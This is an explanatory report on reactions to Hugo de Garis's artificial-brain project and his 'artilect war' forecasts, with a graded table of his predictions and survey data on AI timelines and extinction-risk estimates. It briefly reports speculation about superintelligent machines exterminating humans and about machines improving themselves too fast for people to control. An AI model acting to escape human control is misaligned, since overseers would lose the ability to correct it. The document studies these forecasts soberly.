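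## How did other researchers judge these claims, and how have the forecasts fared?

Reviewers who followed de Garis's project at the time admired his machine more than his plan for a brain. Most of the forecasts he attached dates to failed, though a few came true through technology he hadn't expected. In recent large surveys, AI researchers and forecasters gave a 50% chance that machines will outdo people at nearly everything by sometime in the 2040s or soon after, but changing the wording of the question can move that date by decades.

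### Reviews of the machine and the plan

McLennan wrote his 1999 review for a seminar taught by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. He called the CAM-Brain Machine "a monumental achievement" and thought it would be valuable even if nobody managed to connect its modules, because it could quickly evolve small networks for other uses. He also judged the group to be close to schedule. That was generous, because the group had promised a billion neurons by 2001, and with two years left it had a machine for about 40 million and had not yet produced a robot.

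De Garis expected that once builders had thousands of modules, only "a few die-hard analysts" would want to know how any one of them worked. McLennan disagreed, arguing that an artificial brain would be far easier to study than a living one, since researchers would know its entire structure and could in theory record every signal. He had the better case on this point. Thompson's tone discriminator was hard to analyze because it relied on unknown properties of the silicon, whereas a simulation can reproduce a CAM-Brain module exactly. McLennan also pointed out that the modules couldn't learn once they had evolved, and suggested evolving them again while the robot was in use.

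Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later wrote a paper with de Garis on the China-Brain Project, published a friendly profile of him, *Hugo de Garis*, during the Starlab years. A colleague had asked Goertzel whether de Garis was "truly insane or not". Goertzel thought not, and called de Garis's machine a huge boon to AI research that exposed the mainstream's lack of imagination. But he objected that its fitness functions required someone to specify exactly what a network should output for each input, which he argued isn't possible when the task is learning to deal with other minds.

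This was a good objection to the machine, but it looks weaker as a general rule. Language models learned much of their conversational skill by predicting the exact next token. Human writing provided trillions of correct answers for them, whereas de Garis's team had to write its targets by hand.

The China-Brain Project also had admirers. Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, thought that if the financial crisis drove AI researchers to China, their move might prove one of the downturn's most significant unforeseen effects. David Crookes, a reader of his blog, recalled a book he had read as a teenager that made him envy the Japanese, who seemed about to pioneer thinking computers, but he guessed that this had not happened.

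Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*, an interview that shares its title with Goertzel's profile, asked about researchers who thought such speculation belonged in science fiction. De Garis answered that H. G. Wells and Jules Verne had been remarkably prescient, and that he ignored critics he called "competent dullards". Wells and Verne show that a wild forecast can come true, but their example doesn't help identify which ones will. Evolvable-hardware researchers complained more specifically that their own field had not got past small problems.

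### The quarrel about consequences

In his 2008 paper, de Garis made his most notorious forecast, that humanity would split over whether to build artilects. "Cosmists" would see building them as our destiny, while "Terrans" would fear that artilects might exterminate us and would attack the Cosmists before it was too late. He expected the resulting war to come late this century and kill billions.

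He got that number by extending a graph of deaths in major wars, from a million in the Napoleonic Wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second. Three wars are weak evidence for a trend, and no war since 1945 has come close to the Second World War's death toll.

His other evidence came from votes he took at the end of his talks. He asked whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, and audiences usually split between 60/40 and 40/60. These people had chosen to attend and had just heard him make the case, so their votes are weak evidence of what other people think.

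De Garis also sought philosophers' help. In 2001 he was trying to persuade Peter Singer, the Princeton ethicist, to write a book on "Artilect Ethics". Seven years later he was still complaining that philosophers were largely unaware of the issue.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil shared de Garis's belief in superhuman machines, but the two argued about the results in a BBC programme, with Kurzweil as the optimist and de Garis as the pessimist. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, which would leave no separate species to fight. De Garis replied that Terrans would be just as horrified to see their children turn into something alien, so the spread of such "cyborgs" would bring the war closer. Both predictions were guesses about how billions of people would react to something nobody had seen.

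Goertzel also doubted that the war would happen, and thought any future world war would be about old-fashioned concerns such as religion and money. De Garis later said that the two of them had essentially the same vision and differed over whether the rise of artilects would be peaceful. But Goertzel expected the quarrel between AI's supporters and opponents to become a huge part of public debate, and it has. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* covers the alarm in September 2026 when a researcher resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". It also mentions a petition to halt the development of superintelligence, which is roughly the goal de Garis's Terrans would go to war for.

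### His forecasts against events

De Garis put dates on many of his forecasts, so they are easier to check than most. The earliest one here is from *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), which he wrote in 1989. The forecast of household robots is from his 2001 book, where he asks readers to imagine the world "in about a decade". The forecast for 2030 is from a paper that Wood quotes.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
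|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-like computers with millions or billions of neurons | 1989 | In one to two generations | True by another route: engineers designed them |
| An artificial brain of a billion neurons | 1993 | 2001 | Failed |
| A next-generation brain of a billion neurons | 2001 | About 2005 | Failed |
| The "artilect debate" on everyone's mind | 2001 | Within a few years | Failed on time; a similar debate came about two decades later |
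| Millions of homes with talking robots that clean, teach or babysit | 2001 | About 2011 | Failed; parts came true separately |
| Hundreds of trillions of dollars a year spent on brain-based computing | 2001 | 2011 to 2021 | Failed |
| Artificial brains the world's biggest industry | 2008 | About 2030 | Undecided |

The spending forecast could hardly have come true, because the world economy produced less than $100 trillion in 2021. The forecast about household robots is harder to judge. Millions of people owned robot vacuum cleaners by 2011, but nobody could hold a conversation with one. The public could converse fluently with ChatGPT from 2022, but on phones and computers. Even if de Garis had allowed ten more years, he would have been wrong to predict a single machine that could both clean and converse.

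Whether the forecast for 2030 comes true depends on what counts as an artificial brain. De Garis meant networks of evolved modules, and he expected them to sell because families would want robots to mind the children and walk the dog. He will almost certainly be wrong about those networks. He could be right if all AI counts, though his method would have contributed little to the industry.

He was also too cautious about one thing. In Goertzel's profile, he says "real AI" is still many decades away, and that researchers will probably have to wait until they can scan the brain and study the results on molecular-scale circuits. About 25 years later, machines were proving famous theorems without copying a brain scan or using molecular-scale circuits.

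Kurzweil's record is mixed in a similar way. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2019 a $1,000 computer would match the human brain, which he put at 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. A graphics card at about that price in 2019 managed around 10^13 in ordinary arithmetic, some two thousand times too few, although that is the bottom of Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain. He also predicted that by 2029 computers would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince judges that it is human. That looks much safer. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people who chatted for five minutes with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to play a character, took it for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's date for the "singularity", when machines improve themselves too fast for people to control, is about 2045, according to Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA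 superará a los humanos?*

Bold public forecasts about AI have generally done badly. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct forecast was of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

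Yet Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that most had underestimated it. Superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated it the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. The two results are compatible because the Ledger has settled very few predictions and deliberately collects the most attention-grabbing ones, which de Garis's resemble.

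### Which methods did researchers expect to work?

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom asked 549 people in 2012 and 2013 about machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and 170 replied. They also asked which research approaches might contribute most, and respondents could choose several.

| Approach | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
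| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computing hardware | 37.3% |
| Large-scale datasets | 35.5% |
| Evolutionary algorithms or systems | 29.0% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

De Garis's general approach therefore had respectable support, though "evolutionary algorithms" includes ordinary software, and no respondent was choosing evolved chips specifically. Support for brain emulation came from particular groups. Among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 46% chose it, but none of the 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI researchers did.

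Today's leading systems combine neural networks, fast hardware and enormous datasets, each of which fewer than 40% of respondents had picked. Expert opinion was a weak guide to which methods would matter, so the experts' predicted dates deserve some caution too.

### When did they expect machines to surpass people?

Müller and Bostrom cite a similar poll from 1972, in which 67 British and American computer scientists were asked when computers would reach adult human intelligence. Of these, 17% estimated 20 years and a quarter estimated more than 50. At a 2006 conference for AI's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In Müller and Bostrom's own survey six years later, only 4% said that the chance of machines able to do most jobs would never reach 50%. Opinion may have changed between the two, but doing most jobs is also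 a lower bar than simulating every aspect of a mind.

The largest series of surveys began in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, covers the 2024 round. The last row of the table comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

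| Surveyed | Respondents | Milestone | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most jobs, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | Same | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Same | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Same | 2042 |
| 2026 | Expert panel | Nearly all non-physical work, better than 90% of professionals | 2050, if it happens by 2100 |

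Müller and Bostrom warn that AI forecasts tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made. The series of forecasts since 2016 doesn't fit that pattern, because the predicted wait shrank from 45 years to 18.

The answers depend heavily on the wording, however. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but the 2023 answer was 2116, almost 70 years later than for tasks. In the 2024 round it was 2098. Grace and colleagues don't know why the gap is so large. Before answering, respondents asked about occupations had to think about particular ones, such as surgeons and truck drivers, which may have brought the practical obstacles to mind.

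A second difference is only in the form of the answers. Some respondents named the year when the chance would reach 50%, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 20 or 50 years ahead, and their answers implied an average of 34 years. The published figure of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

The 2026 date also needs careful reading. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the year in which most of its panel would *agree* that such a system existed, assuming that they did so before 2100. The median expert put the chance of agreement before 2100 at 80%. Without that assumption, someone who held the median view on each question would put the chance of agreement at 50% by a year between 2050 and 2065.

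### Who answers, and how good are they at it?

Two of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed came from conferences they had organised, and 72 of the 170 replies were from enthusiasts for general AI. Sceptics may have chosen not to respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 other non-respondents for their views by email, but only three replied, too few to show what the rest thought.

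The later surveys are much larger but have the same problem. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), only about 10% of the researchers invited in 2024 replied. The sample probably also had too few people from the leading AI companies, who are the most likely to have seen the strongest models, because the organisers looked for names at conferences where those companies now publish less.

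*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that nobody has a record of predicting human-level AI correctly either. Shorter-term forecasts offer a partial check. In a 2025 survey the paper cites, a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30%. One of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, was solved with Claude's help in November 2026.

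The expert panel also underestimated the pace of progress in spring 2026. Its median forecast was that by the end of the year, the best model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

The newest survey shows how much the answer depends on how the goal is defined. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Of these, 22% said that general AI, defined as matching a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, already existed. Only 6% said the same of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best human experts in many fields. The sample was small, but "a wide range" of tasks is an easier standard to meet than the expert panel's "every" non-physical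 occupation.

Researchers take seriously the possibility that machines will go beyond human level. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median 75% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human at most jobs within 30 years of matching people at them. The most-cited researchers gave a median 50% chance. None of these surveys asked about de Garis's figure of a trillion trillion.

Opinion on the danger has moved towards him. Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers in the 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The wording of the question affects these answers less than it affects the predicted dates. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that four versions of the question produced medians of 5% or 10% in 2023. Most of the researchers in the Cybernews survey, though, saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in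 its effects on society.
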